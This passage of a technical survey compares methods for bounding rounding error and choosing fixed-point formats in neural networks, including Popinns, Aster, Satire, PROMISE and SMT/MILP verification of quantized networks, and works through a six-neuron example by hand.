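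Smooth activations need their own rule, which can be derived from the slope of the curve. Benmaghnia and colleagues approximate the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent with straight-line pieces but don't give the constraints for them. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x) has a slope of at most 1/4, so it shrinks an input error at least fourfold. To keep the output error within 2^−f, the input needs f − 1 correct fractional bits. The input error then contributes at most half of the allowed output error, and the straight-line approximation can contribute the other half, 2^−(f + 1). For f = 8, about 40 equal pieces between −8 and 8 are accurate enough, ignoring rounding when the code evaluates them. The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of up to 1, so its input needs f + 1 correct fractional bits.

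### The two earlier versions for networks

Martel's group had already built two tuning methods for networks before Popinns:

| | 2019 version | 2022 version | Popinns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | floating-point | fixed-point | fixed-point |
| Separate formats for | each neuron | each neuron and each weight | each neuron, layer input and layer output |
| The user sets | a percentage of error | a maximum output error and a word size | the fractional bits of the output |
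| Solver | linear programming | linear programming | Z3 |

The 2019 version keeps floating-point arithmetic and uses a forward and a backward analysis to find a smaller type for each neuron. The user chooses the percentage by which the new network may differ from the original. If that percentage is the share of answers that may change, error bounds alone cannot guarantee that the network stays within it, for the reason given earlier.

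The 2022 version switches to fixed-point numbers. The user chooses a maximum output error and a word size T of 8, 16 or 32 bits. Some constraints make every value and every product fit into T − 1 bits plus a sign. Others set the fractional bits of the outputs and prevent any neuron from having more fractional bits than its inputs. The last constraint is meant to limit the error of each neuron. Benmaghnia and colleagues first bound this error by a sum of powers of two, which includes the truncation that the Popinns derivation omits:

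error ≤ Σ_j (2^(M_x − L_w) + 2^(M_w − L_x)) + n · 2^−L_u + 2^(−L_u + 1)

Here L_x, L_w and L_u are the fractional bits of the inputs, weights and output, and M_x and M_w describe the sizes of the inputs and weights.

The next step, which turns this bound into a linear constraint, is invalid because it replaces the exponent of the sum with the sum of the exponents. For example, 2^−3 + 2^−3 is 2^−2, but the exponents add up to −6. The more terms a neuron has, the smaller its error appears under this constraint. The constraint is also a lower bound on a sum of many formats, so there may be no least solution, and an ordinary linear programming solver can return fractions of a bit.

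### A network with six neurons

The example network from the 2022 paper is small enough to check by hand. It has three layers of two neurons each, with ReLU after the first two. The inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, and the outputs may be off by at most 0.02. The last two columns show the results Benmaghnia and colleagues obtained with fixed-point arithmetic.

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Exact value | Fixed-point value | Fractional bits |
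|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3.5, 0.25 | −2 | 5.125 | 5.125 | 9 |
| a₂ | −1.06, 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.43 | 4.4287 | 10 |
| b₁ | −0.75, 4.85 | 1.2 | 18.8418 | 18.8340 | 9 |
| b₂ | 2.1, 0.48 | 0.5 | 13.3889 | 13.3867 | 9 |
| c₁ | −5, 12.4 | 3 | 74.8136 | 74.8242 | 10 |
| c₂ | 0.2, −2 | 1 | −22.0094 | −22.0078 | 10 |

The Popinns rule starts from the outputs. Five fractional bits would allow an error of 0.031, which is too large, while six allow 0.0156, so f_y = 6. Every layer has n = 2 inputs, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ = 1.

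In the last layer, the largest weight of c₁ is 12.4, so i_Ω = 4 and the inputs b₁ and b₂ need 6 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 12 bits. Nine bits would be enough for c₂, whose largest weight is 2, but both neurons use the same inputs, so the larger count applies. The largest input is 18.84, so i_Ψ = 5 and the weights need 6 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 13 bits.

The middle layer's outputs now need 12 bits. Its largest weight is 4.85, so a₁ and a₂ need 12 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 17 bits. The first layer's outputs therefore need 17 bits, and its largest weight is 4.1, so the network's inputs need 17 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 22 bits.

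| Layer | Output bits | Weight bits | Input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Middle | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| First | 17 | 20 | 22 |

An error calculation with the actual weights confirms most of this. If every rounding error reaches its limit in the least favourable direction, the running total for c₁ is off by about 0.011. Cutting it to six fractional bits can add 0.0156, for a total error of about 0.026, which exceeds the permitted 0.02. The missing shift error therefore matters even in this tiny network. With seven fractional bits on the output, the total error is about 0.019, which is within the limit.

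### Why the rule asks for so many bits

Near this input, no ReLU changes its value, so the network is a linear function. Multiplying out the layers gives

c₁ = 123.66 · x₁ − 67.57 · x₂ − 138.72

If both inputs are off by up to 2^−f, then c₁ is off by up to 191.2 · 2^−f. 14 bits are enough to keep this below 2^−6, but the rule gives 22.

Three of the extra bits come from reserving half of the permitted error for the weights in each layer. About four more come from replacing every weight in a layer with the largest one, rounded up to a power of two. In the last layer, for example, the weights 5 and 12.4 add up to 17.4, but the rule counts them as 16 + 16. The rest come from partial cancellation, which a rule that handles one layer at a time cannot take into account. An error in an input reaches c₁ through both b₁ and b₂, and one path can offset part of the other.

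The first of these increases is reasonable, since the weights do have errors. Replacing n · Ω with the sum of the weights' magnitudes would reduce the second. The constraint would stay linear because the weights, and therefore their sum, are known constants. This change would lower the requirement for the network's inputs from 22 bits to 20.

### Why the 2022 formats use fewer

Benmaghnia and colleagues store a₁ with 9 fractional bits and a₂ with 10, where the Popinns rule requires 17 for each. They store b₁ and b₂ with 9, where the rule requires 12. The errors they observed, 0.0106 on c₁ and 0.0016 on c₂, are still below 0.02.

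A good part of this is luck. The computed b₁ is too low by 0.0078 and b₂ by 0.0022. Multiplying by the weights −5 and 12.4 turns these into errors of +0.039 and −0.027 on c₁, which mostly cancel. The other roundings happen to reduce the remainder slightly, to 0.0106. If the two errors had been of the same sign, they would have added up to 0.066 in magnitude, more than three times the limit. The second output has small weights, so it was at little risk of exceeding the limit.

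The paper's own error formula does not support these formats either. For c₁, the nine bits on b₁ and b₂ alone contribute 2^(2 − 9) + 2^(3 − 9), or 0.023. The printed constraints do not account for this error because of the invalid step. Six fractional bits for every neuron and none for any weight would also satisfy them. Truncating each weight to an integer turns 4.85 into 4 and 12.4 into 12, which gives a c₁ of about 9 instead of 74.8.

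The tool did not return that solution, so it must use constraints other than the printed ones. The printed constraints don't allow c₂ to have more fractional bits than b₁ and b₂, but in the tool's formats c₂ has 10 and b₁ and b₂ have 9.

The word size also limits the size of the formats. The 2022 tool requires every product to fit into 32 bits, so a weight and an input can use only about 30 bits in total. With the Popinns formats, a product in the first layer has 20 + 22 = 42 fractional bits, so the code needs 64-bit integers to hold it before the shift.

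The C code printed in the paper contains a separate mistake. It stores the weights 0.25 and 4.1 as 16 and 262, which are correct for six fractional bits, but the shifts that follow assume nine and ten bits respectively. Run as printed, the code gives 5.016 for a₁ and 2.507 for a₂, instead of the published 5.125 and 4.4287. Changing the stored weights to 128 and 4,198 reproduces the published values exactly, so the table of results seems to come from a correct version of the program.

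### From one input to a box

These figures are all for the single input (2, 0.5), but a guarantee has to cover a range of inputs. If x₁ varies from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₂ from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the ranges in the second column. All four hidden neurons stay positive for all these inputs, so the network remains linear and the exact ranges are also easy to compute.

| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | Exact range |
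|---|---|---|
| a₁ | [3.25, 7.00] | [3.25, 7.00] |
| a₂ | [1.85, 7.01] | [1.85, 7.01] |
| b₁ | [4.92, 32.76] | [5.11, 32.57] |
| b₂ | [8.21, 18.56] | [8.72, 18.06] |
| c₁ | [−58.96, 208.59] | [−20.80, 170.43] |
| c₂ | [−35.15, −8.87] | [−30.15, −13.87] |

The layer inputs still need 12, 17 and 22 bits, because these numbers depend only on the weights. The weights need more bits in layers where the largest input has passed a power of two. In the first layer, the largest input grows from 2 to 2.5, so the weights need 21 bits instead of 20. In the last layer, it grows from 18.84 to more than 32, so the weights need 14 bits instead of 13. The weights in the middle layer still need 17 bits.

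The integer parts grow too. At the original input, five integer bits and a sign are enough for b₁, but at (1.5, 1) b₁ reaches 32.57 and needs six. The smaller format would overflow on hardware that stores only the chosen bits. The exact range of b₁ also needs the sixth bit. For c₂, the looser interval requires an extra bit because it extends past −32, which the exact range does not.

The box also contains inputs for which nine fractional bits on b₁ and b₂ are not enough. At (2.3, 0.5), the exact values are b₁ = 16.51195 and b₂ = 15.44126. Truncating them to nine fractional bits lowers b₁ by 0.00023 and b₂ by 0.00181. Even if the program computed everything else exactly, c₁ would be off by 12.4 · 0.00181 − 5 · 0.00023, or about 0.0212, which is over the limit of 0.02. This input is only 0.3 away from the one that passed the test.

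## Measured results and comparison with other error bounds

We can check a six-neuron network by hand, but run times and savings only become visible on larger networks. Ben Khalifa lists eight test networks for Popinns, with 126 to 10,405 parameters, 64 to 144 inputs and 4 to 12 output classes. Five contain convolutional layers, and the largest consists of four fully connected layers.

### Popinns on a microcontroller

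Ben Khalifa and Martel report that the fixed-point networks run faster and use less energy than the floating-point ones on an STM32 Nucleo, a small development board. Ben Khalifa charts the times for all eight networks and the energy for four of them.

It is hard to tell how far these savings would carry over to other hardware, because the slides are inconsistent about which processor was used. They name an STM32-F756ZG but describe a 120 MHz Cortex-M3 with 128 KB of memory, which fits a different chip, the F207ZG. The F756ZG can do single-precision arithmetic in hardware, but a Cortex-M3 has to emulate it in software, which makes any integer version look fast by comparison.

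The units are also puzzling. The time axis extends to 1.8 seconds, or 216 million clock cycles, far more than one run of such a small network should need, so the times probably cover many runs. But the energy axis ends at 0.35 microjoules, which a processor drawing 50 milliwatts uses in seven microseconds.

Ben Khalifa also reports that an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules, while a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7. Networks with guaranteed error bounds will usually save less energy than these figures suggest, because they need numbers wider than 8 bits. The inputs of the six-neuron network, for example, need 22 fractional bits.

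A measured error within the user's threshold on sample inputs is weak evidence that such a tool works, as the 2022 formats for the six-neuron network showed.

The tool took about 3.4 seconds to process the 13,305-parameter collision-avoidance network, which has the shape used in the aircraft system ACAS Xu. Writing the fixed-point code took 1.54 seconds, generating the constraints 0.98, solving them with Z3 0.87, and the range analysis 0.019. A faster solver could therefore save at most about a quarter of the time.

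### The 2019 and 2022 experiments

Ioualalen and Martel's 2019 version was designed for interpolators, networks that compute mathematical functions. In *Neural Network Precision Tuning Using Stochastic Arithmetic* (2022), Ferro, Graillat and colleagues point out that this version measures error against a computed reference, which may itself contain rounding errors.

In 2022 Benmaghnia and colleagues tested four interpolators and three classifiers with 33 to 200 neurons. With 32-bit words, the constraints had a solution for an error threshold of 2^−10 on all seven networks, and for 2^−20 on one that computes a hyperbolic sine. With 16-bit words, six of the seven reached 2^−4. With 8-bit words, only two reached 2^−1, and three had no solution even for a threshold of 1.

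These results show which constraints the solver could satisfy, but the constraints as printed do not bound the error. In a separate check, the fixed-point versions of two classifiers gave the same classifications as the originals on eight inputs each.

The reported memory savings range from 24 to 95 percent at a threshold of 2^−7, but they count only the neurons' outputs. The largest saving was for a cancer classifier, whose outputs went from 600 bytes to 32. The 568 bytes saved are less than 2 percent of the 30,000 bytes that its 7,500 weights take up at 32 bits each. The 32-byte figure is also suspicious, because it leaves fewer than two bits for each of the 150 neurons, while the printed constraints require at least seven fractional bits for each. Perhaps the tool allotted no bits to neurons whose output was zero for all the sample inputs.

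These networks were small because the linear programming solver, a Python routine, could not handle many constraints. The network with 200 neurons already produced 51,700 constraints.

### Adding up real errors in Aster

In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) treat the errors as real unknowns and only the bit counts as integers. Because the constraints are linear, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Their tool, Aster, measures error against exact arithmetic and handles fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activations.

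An error of 2^−π is not linear in the number of fractional bits π. Aster gets around this by giving each possible value of π a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If π may be anything from 4 to 8, the constraints are

z₄ + z₅ + z₆ + z₇ + z₈ = 1

error = 2^−4 z₄ + 2^−5 z₅ + 2^−6 z₆ + 2^−7 z₇ + 2^−8 z₈

The powers of two are constants, so both lines are linear without approximation. The solver turns on exactly one switch, which selects the corresponding error. It can then add errors of different sizes without rounding each sum up to a power of two, as the purely integer constraints must.

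From layer to layer, Aster multiplies the error by the largest sum of weight magnitudes in any neuron and adds two new errors, one for the dot product and one for the bias. Lohar and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output neuron has weights 0.1 and 0.2. The inputs are exact, and the output may be off by 0.1. With four fractional bits in the first layer and five in the second, the total error is at most

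0.3 · (2^−4 + 2^−4) + 2^−5 + 2^−5 = 0.1

which is just within the limit. The published example multiplies by 0.35 instead of 0.3 because it uses the weights of the first layer rather than the second. This rules out the solution above and costs an extra bit. In a network with larger weights in the second layer, the same mistake would make the bound too low.

The paper's general formula uses the correct layer but never multiplies the input error by the first layer's weights. If those weights add up to 10, an input error of 2^−20 contributes ten times as much as the formula allows for. This omission does not affect networks with exact inputs. The soundness proof is only a sketch and does not work through these factors.

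Aster uses interval arithmetic to prove that its ranges hold for the whole input box. It also requires each range to fit its number format after the error is added, so it includes an overflow check that the sampled ranges of Popinns cannot provide.

### One rounding for a whole dot product

Aster's constraints count only one error per dot product, however many terms it has. To justify this, the generated code carries out the sum with extra fractional bits. For p products and a result with π fractional bits, it uses

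π + ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1

fractional bits. Cutting each product to this length loses at most 2^−(π + 1) over the whole sum. Rounding the result to the nearest number with π fractional bits adds at most the same again, for a total of 2^−π. A neuron with 500 inputs needs ten extra bits, but only while the sum is being computed. This accounts for the final rounding, which the Popinns rule leaves out. The weights also have to be rounded, and in the worst case the published format for them can add another 2^−π, which one or two more bits would reduce.

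Intermediate sums may even overflow, as long as the final result fits in the format. In a format that holds values from −32 to just under 32, the sum 20 + 20 − 15 first reaches 40, which wraps around to −24. Subtracting 15 gives −39, which wraps around to 25, the correct answer.

The six-neuron network allows a direct comparison with the Popinns rule. Its largest sums of weight magnitudes are 5.16, 5.6 and 17.4, and the permitted error is 0.02. With the input error multiplied correctly, the following formats satisfy Aster's error constraint:

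| | Popinns rule | Aster's constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | 22 | 17 |
| First layer's outputs | 17 | 16 |
| Second layer's outputs | 12 | 13 |
| Network outputs | 6 | 10 |
| Weights, by layer | 20, 17, 13 | 20, 18, 17 |

The total error is at most 0.013, or 0.018 if every dot product is off by twice the stated amount, compared with 0.026 for the Popinns formats. Aster's approach uses five fewer bits on the inputs, where repeated rounding up to powers of two has the most effect, but more near the output.

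### Aster and Daisy on controllers

Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 neural controllers for systems such as pendulums, cars and drones. The networks had 60 to 44,545 parameters. Aster found formats for 15 of them with a permitted error of 0.001, and for 14 with a permitted error of 0.00001. Three failed at both levels because their computed ranges grew to around a billion. Aster found a solution for one of these three when a single input was narrowed from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129], so loose ranges can prevent a solution as well as add bits to the format.

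Lohar and colleagues compared Aster with Daisy, a tool that analyses general numerical programs. Like Aster, Daisy bounds real-valued errors, but it searches for formats by changing some of them and repeating the whole error analysis. It cannot handle loops or matrices, so they had to write out every multiplication. Of the 15 controllers that Aster could solve, Daisy solved nine under the looser error limit and six under the stricter one, within five hours each.

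They then compiled the results for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can use numbers of any width, and counted clock cycles. These are six of the nine controllers that both tools solved at the looser limit:

| Controller | Parameters | Cycles, Daisy | Cycles, Aster | Tuning time, Daisy | Tuning time, Aster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 375 | 24 | 25 | 197 s | 2.3 s |
| Single pendulum | 775 | 23 | 25 | 238 s | 3.5 s |
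| Double pendulum | 825 | 36 | 27 | 247 s | 3.8 s |
| Cruise control | 980 | 49 | 44 | 292 s | 7.3 s |
| Drone | 3,457 | 62 | 48 | 2,033 s | 51 s |
| Unicycle car | 3,500 | 178 | 27 | 9,981 s | 50 s |

Aster's code was faster on five of the nine, equally fast on two and slower on two. The comparison of bits is less clear because each tool mostly does better by its own measure. Daisy gives every value its own format and usually needs fewer bits in total for the written-out program. Aster uses common formats within a layer, which wastes some bits but keeps the loops. For four of the larger networks, the written-out code had between 36,000 and 134,000 lines and was too large to compile in five hours, while Aster's versions with loops had fewer than 60 lines.

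When a solution existed, the solver found it in at most 0.15 seconds. The largest network still took 3.8 hours, nearly all of it outside the solver. Representing errors as real numbers limits the choice of solver. Lohar and colleagues found that two widely used commercial solvers ignore differences smaller than about 10^−6, which is too coarse for an error of 2^−32 (about 2 × 10^−10). They used SCIP, whose tolerance they could set to 10^−15. Integer bit counts avoid this problem.

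### Errors as small changes to the weights

*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) follows numerical analysts in studying the backward error rather than the distance between the computed and exact outputs. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights that would make exact arithmetic give the computed output. If it is smaller than the uncertainty already in the weights, more precise arithmetic would not make the answer more trustworthy.

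Each floating-point operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. In single precision with rounding to nearest, u is 2^−24. In a dot product with n terms, each product goes through at most n roundings, one for the multiplication and the rest for additions. All of them together change it by a relative amount of at most

γ_n = nu / (1 − nu)

The computed sum therefore equals the exact sum for weights that differ from the originals by at most this fraction. With 500 inputs, the fraction is 0.003 percent in single precision and 32 percent in half precision. With 2,048 or more inputs, half precision has no bound because the product *nu* is at least 1.

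The activation function adds its own rounding error, of up to ℓu. To turn this into a change of the weights, Beuzeville and colleagues use the function's condition number

κ(v) = |v · φ′(v) / φ(v)|

which is the relative change in the output divided by a small relative change in the input. A relative error of ℓu in the output corresponds to one of ℓu/κ in the input, so for a whole layer n becomes n + ℓ/κ. They found ℓ = 2 for the hyperbolic tangent. At v = 3, κ is about 0.03 and the activation counts as much as 67 extra terms. At v = 8, it counts as much as 550,000, and the bound on the backward error exceeds 3 percent in single precision. The output is still very accurate there. The curve is so flat that only a large change in the input could reproduce even a tiny error in the output.

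To first order, the output error is at most the backward error times the condition number of the whole network. The condition number depends on the input, so a guarantee for an input box would also need a bound on the condition number over that box.

### From n to √n

The worst case assumes that all rounding errors push in the same direction. If they average zero and earlier errors do not affect the average of later ones, they partly cancel, and Beuzeville and colleagues can replace nu by about λ√n · u. The constant λ sets the probability that the bound holds. For a network with N weights, this probability is at least

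1 − 2N · e^(−λ²/2)

One test network has about 897,000 weights, so λ has to be about 6.2 for a probability of 99 percent. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the factor is then 173 instead of 784. The experiments use λ = 1, for which the formula gives a negative probability, so the plotted curves show typical behaviour but are not guaranteed bounds.

If the weights also average zero, as they roughly do in many trained networks, the factor no longer grows with n. For normally distributed weights, it is about 2.5 plus the activation function's contribution.

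The experiments support these growth rates. On random one-layer networks with only positive weights, the √n bound followed the observed error almost exactly. With weights centred on zero, it overestimated the error, and the constant bound fitted better. The constant bound also fitted better for two networks trained to recognize clothing, one fully connected and one convolutional, which Beuzeville and colleagues tested on ten images at a time. The convolutional network had about a tenth of the fully connected network's backward error but a similar output error, so it was about ten times as sensitive to small changes.

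The √n result assumes that errors average zero. It does not apply to the generated fixed-point code, which truncates, because truncation errors all have the same sign. Rounding to nearest would remove most of this bias, and stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down with probabilities that make the average error zero, would satisfy the assumption exactly. If error grew with √n instead of n, the ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits in the Popinns rule could be halved.

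### Choosing the precision of each neuron

This theory also suggests which neurons need precise arithmetic. Mary (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, presents a criterion based on the relative error of each neuron's output. The error from a dot product is proportional to two condition numbers multiplied together, that of the activation function and that of the sum itself:

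κ_sum = (sum of the magnitudes of the terms) / |sum|

In the six-neuron network, the terms of c₁ are −94.2, 166.0 and 3, which add up to 74.8. Their magnitudes add up to 263.2, so κ_sum is 3.5. κ_sum increases as more of the terms cancel. A ReLU with a clearly negative input has a condition number of zero, because its output is zero whatever the rounding error.

The algorithm first computes a layer in an 8-bit floating-point format with four significant bits. It then estimates the condition numbers and recomputes only the neurons where the product exceeds a chosen tolerance, using half precision. To reduce the computation needed for the estimate, it treats the numerator of κ_sum as a constant and does not account for how strongly later layers amplify the error.

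Mary and three co-workers tested this algorithm on networks with three to eight layers that classify digits or clothing. With ReLU, they could match the test accuracy of half precision while computing more than 80 percent of the dot products only in eight bits. Mary expects this to reduce the running time by about 40 percent, based on a model in which half precision takes twice as long as 8-bit arithmetic. In this model, recomputing 20 percent of the neurons in half precision saves 30 percent of the time, and saving 40 percent requires recomputing no more than 10 percent. The algorithm does not guarantee a bound on the output error because of the two simplifications.

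### Error bounds for millions of operations

*SATIRE* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) bounds the floating-point error of much larger programs. Its tool, Satire, calculates the derivative of the output with respect to each intermediate value, which measures how strongly that value affects the output. It multiplies each derivative by the rounding error made at that point, adds up the results and uses an optimizer to find the largest total over the input box.

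Derivatives account for cancellation between paths. In the six-neuron network, an error in a₂ reaches c₁ through b₁ with a factor of −5 · 4.85 = −24.25 and through b₂ with a factor of 12.4 · 0.48 = 5.95. The derivative is their sum, −18.3, while a layer-by-layer bound that ignores signs would use a factor of at least 30.2. Satire computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, whereas the earlier tool FPTaylor follows every path separately and can handle only about 200 operations.

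The largest test program multiplies two 128 × 128 matrices and has about 4.2 million operations. The analysis took 14 minutes, or 9 minutes when Satire summarized parts of the program instead of expanding them fully. The test programs are numerical routines rather than neural networks, but matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a neural network.

Tirpankar and colleagues tested twelve programs that mix single and double precision, using a million random inputs for each. The error bounds were 1.6 to 19 times the observed errors. For the large matrix product, the bound was 0.0020 and the observed error was 0.0008.

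Satire drops terms that contain products of two rounding errors. The paper justifies this by claiming that such terms are about as small as the smallest single-precision numbers, below 1.2 × 10^−38, but u² is 2^−48, or about 3.6 × 10^−15. Terms of this size are still negligible in most single-precision programs, but omitting them means the bound is not strictly proven, and they could matter with only four significant bits.

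Adding numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, can reduce the error bound of a floating-point network. For 1,024 numbers, this method had an error bound of 5.7 × 10^−13, compared with 2.9 × 10^−11 for adding them one after another. The bound is 51 times smaller because each term is rounded fewer times. Adding in pairs would make no difference in a fixed-point sum, because adding numbers of the same format is exact unless it overflows.

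### Random rounding and trial runs

Ferro and colleagues use PROMISE, a tool that tests number formats by running the program. To get a reliable reference result, it runs the program three times in double precision, rounding each operation up or down at random with equal probability. Digits on which the three results agree are probably correct, and a statistical formula estimates their number with 95 percent confidence. PROMISE then tries lowering groups of variables from double to single precision and from single to half, and keeps a change if the result still agrees with the reference to the required number of digits.

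On a small digit classifier with 76 adjustable formats, PROMISE could keep 42 in half precision even when the output had to match the reference to 13 digits. All the half-precision neurons were in the first layer. The search took more than 15 minutes for most accuracy requirements. For seven digits, PROMISE tried 260 combinations.

PROMISE tunes the network for one input at a time. When five correct digits were required, a network that approximates the sine function could use eight half-precision formats at the input 0.5 but only four at 2.37. Ferro and colleagues regard such differences as slight because the general pattern stays the same. But the differences matter for a guarantee, so a sound analysis would still have to check the formats that PROMISE proposes.

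### What each bound covers

| Method | Guarantee | Reference | Tightness | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popinns | Error bound within the sampled ranges, apart from the gaps in its layer rules | Original floating-point network | 22 input bits where 14 are enough, in the six-neuron network | 13,305 parameters |
| Aster | Error bound for a whole input box, apart from the gaps described above | Exact arithmetic | Compared with Daisy's formats, not with observed errors | 44,545 parameters |
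| Worst-case backward error | Limit on the equivalent change in the weights | Exact arithmetic | Very pessimistic on trained networks | About 897,000 weights |
| Probabilistic backward error | The same, with high probability if rounding errors average zero | Exact arithmetic | Close for positive random weights, pessimistic for trained ones | About 897,000 weights |
| Satire | First-order error bound for a whole input box | Exact arithmetic | 1.6 to 19 times the observed error | 4.2 million operations |
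| PROMISE | Agreement to a set number of digits on one input | Estimate of the exact result | No bound to compare | Image classifier with 111 adjustable formats |

The methods ran on different problems, such as bounding the error of a million double-precision operations and choosing formats for ten thousand weights, so the last column does not rank them. They also measure error against different references. Popinns uses the original network, so to get a bound relative to exact arithmetic, an engineer has to add that network's own rounding error, which an analysis such as Satire's can bound.

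## Encoding the exact machine arithmetic

An SMT solver can reason about the computed value itself, rather than bound its distance from a reference, if it has a formula for every bit operation in the network. If the solver shows that no input violates a stated property, the property holds for the network as the formula describes it, without a separate estimate of rounding error.

### One neuron as bit operations

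A bit-vector is a row of bits of fixed length. SMT formulas can apply a processor's own operations to it, such as shifts and additions that wrap around. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe each neuron by three equations between integers with F fractional bits:

s = Σ_j w_j · x_j

t = b + (s shifted right by F places)

y = 0 if t < 0, M if t ≥ M, and t otherwise

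The last line is a ReLU with an upper limit M, a variant that is common in quantized networks.

For the first neuron of the six-neuron network with F = 2, the weights 3.5 and 0.25 become 14 and 1, the bias −2 becomes −8, and the inputs 2 and 0.5 become 8 and 2. Then s = 114, which the shift reduces to 28, and adding the bias gives t = 20, which represents 5.0. The exact value is 5.125, so the shift loses 0.125, and the formula reproduces this loss exactly.

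The paper defines the quantized neuron as rounding towards zero, but an arithmetic shift rounds down. For s = −114, the shift gives −29 and rounding towards zero gives −28. The formula therefore matches an implementation that shifts, such as the C code from Popinns, but not the paper's definition.

To check a property, the tool builds a formula that requires the input to lie in the allowed region, every neuron to obey its equations, and the output to violate the property. Any solution to this formula is a counterexample.

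### Why the formula grows so fast

The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more. With 8-bit words and 784 inputs, s needs 26 bits. Bit-vector solvers usually translate the formula into one over Boolean variables, each representing a single bit.

A classifier with 784 inputs and layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons has 52,544 weights. With 6-bit words, adding up the products alone takes more than a million one-bit additions. The Popinns rule would need 1,092 unknowns and no search for the same network, but the bit-vector solver has to rule out every input. There are up to 3^784 inputs if each pixel may become one grey level lighter or darker.

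The formula also fixes the number formats in advance, so an engineer who wants to know whether seven bits are enough must build a new formula and start again.

### From hours to seconds

Giacobbe and colleagues tested whether any small change to an image of a handwritten digit could change the digit predicted by a classifier of this shape. The order in which the formula adds the products greatly affected how long the solver Boolector took, although it does not affect the result when the sum cannot overflow. The table gives median times per image, with a limit of 16 hours.

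| Word size | Adding left to right | Adding in a balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 bits | out of time | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | out of time | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | out of time | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | out of time | 8 h 58 min |

Three other solvers, including Z3, failed even at 6 bits. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons took a median of 3 h 39 min at 6 bits and timed out at 7 bits.

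Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) made the formula smaller in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. They first ran an interval analysis, like the range analysis described earlier, and removed ReLU cases that can never occur. They also gave each sum only as many bits as its range requires and reused products, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted left by one bit.

On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, the median time per digit image fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Part of this came from a newer SAT solver inside Boolector, which cut the median with the old formula to 2,798 seconds. These medians exclude images on which a method timed out, so they understate the improvement. When pixels could change by up to four grey levels, the new method solved 54 problems and the old formula at most one.

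Nearly all of the gain came from simplifying the ReLUs, so even an exact method depends heavily on good ranges. With all three techniques, the tool solved 318 problems. Without the ReLU simplification it solved 88, while dropping either of the other techniques reduced the total by at most three.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying ReLU networks over real numbers is NP-complete and so probably easier. The PSPACE-hardness proof relies on extremely wide words. A width of 2^k bits takes only about k digits to write, so a short problem description can contain a neuron whose value stores an entire truth table.

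Henzinger and colleagues cite the theorem as part of the reason these tools scale so badly, but it has little relevance to networks with 8-bit words. Running such a network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, so the problem is still in NP for ordinary properties. The long run times at 6 to 10 bits must have other causes, such as the size of the formula.

### Shifts as linear inequalities

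Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, replace bit-vectors by mixed-integer linear programming, which Aster also uses. The difficulty is the shift, since linear constraints have no operation for rounding. They introduce an integer ζ for the shifted value and require

s/2^F − c ≤ ζ ≤ s/2^F

where c is a constant from 1 − 2^−F up to, but not including, 1. In the example above, s/4 = 28.5. With c = 0.75, ζ must lie between 27.75 and 28.5, so it can only be 28. Switches that are 0 or 1 handle the ReLU and saturation, which replaces a value that is too large by the largest one the format can hold. Wrap-around is hard to express this way, so the method suits hardware that saturates. (The worked examples let 8-bit numbers run from −256 to 255, but the general formula correctly gives −128 to 127.)

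The solver stores every variable as a double-precision number, so increasing the word length barely affects its speed. On the two networks from the 2021 paper, it solved all 800 problems, while the improved bit-vector method timed out on 288 of them. It was also 8.5 to 15 times as fast as that method.

However, the mixed-integer solver timed out more often than an older bit-vector encoding on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where the task was to prove that a network never gives certain advice in certain situations. It timed out on 20 problems even with eight threads, compared with 5 for the older encoding.

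The encoding is mathematically exact, but the solver allows small constraint violations. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^−2B. For 10-bit words, this leaves a gap of 2^−20, slightly less than the 10^−6 tolerance common in commercial solvers, so a solver could accept 27 when the correct result is 28. Choosing c separately for each shift would leave a much larger gap.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), combines a fast abstract analysis with mixed-integer programming to check whether corrupted bits in memory could change a network's decision. It handles networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits. It quantizes only the stored parameters and assumes that the network computes in floating point, so it has no shifts or integer sums to encode.

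### Checking the program itself

A formula for the layers can still differ from the code that runs. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) starts from the network's C code instead. The user adds statements that restrict the inputs and state the property to check, and the program checker ESBMC translates the code and these statements into an SMT problem, using either fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic. In principle, such a tool can also find programming mistakes that no error bound would reveal, like the faulty MAX macro in the Popinns code.

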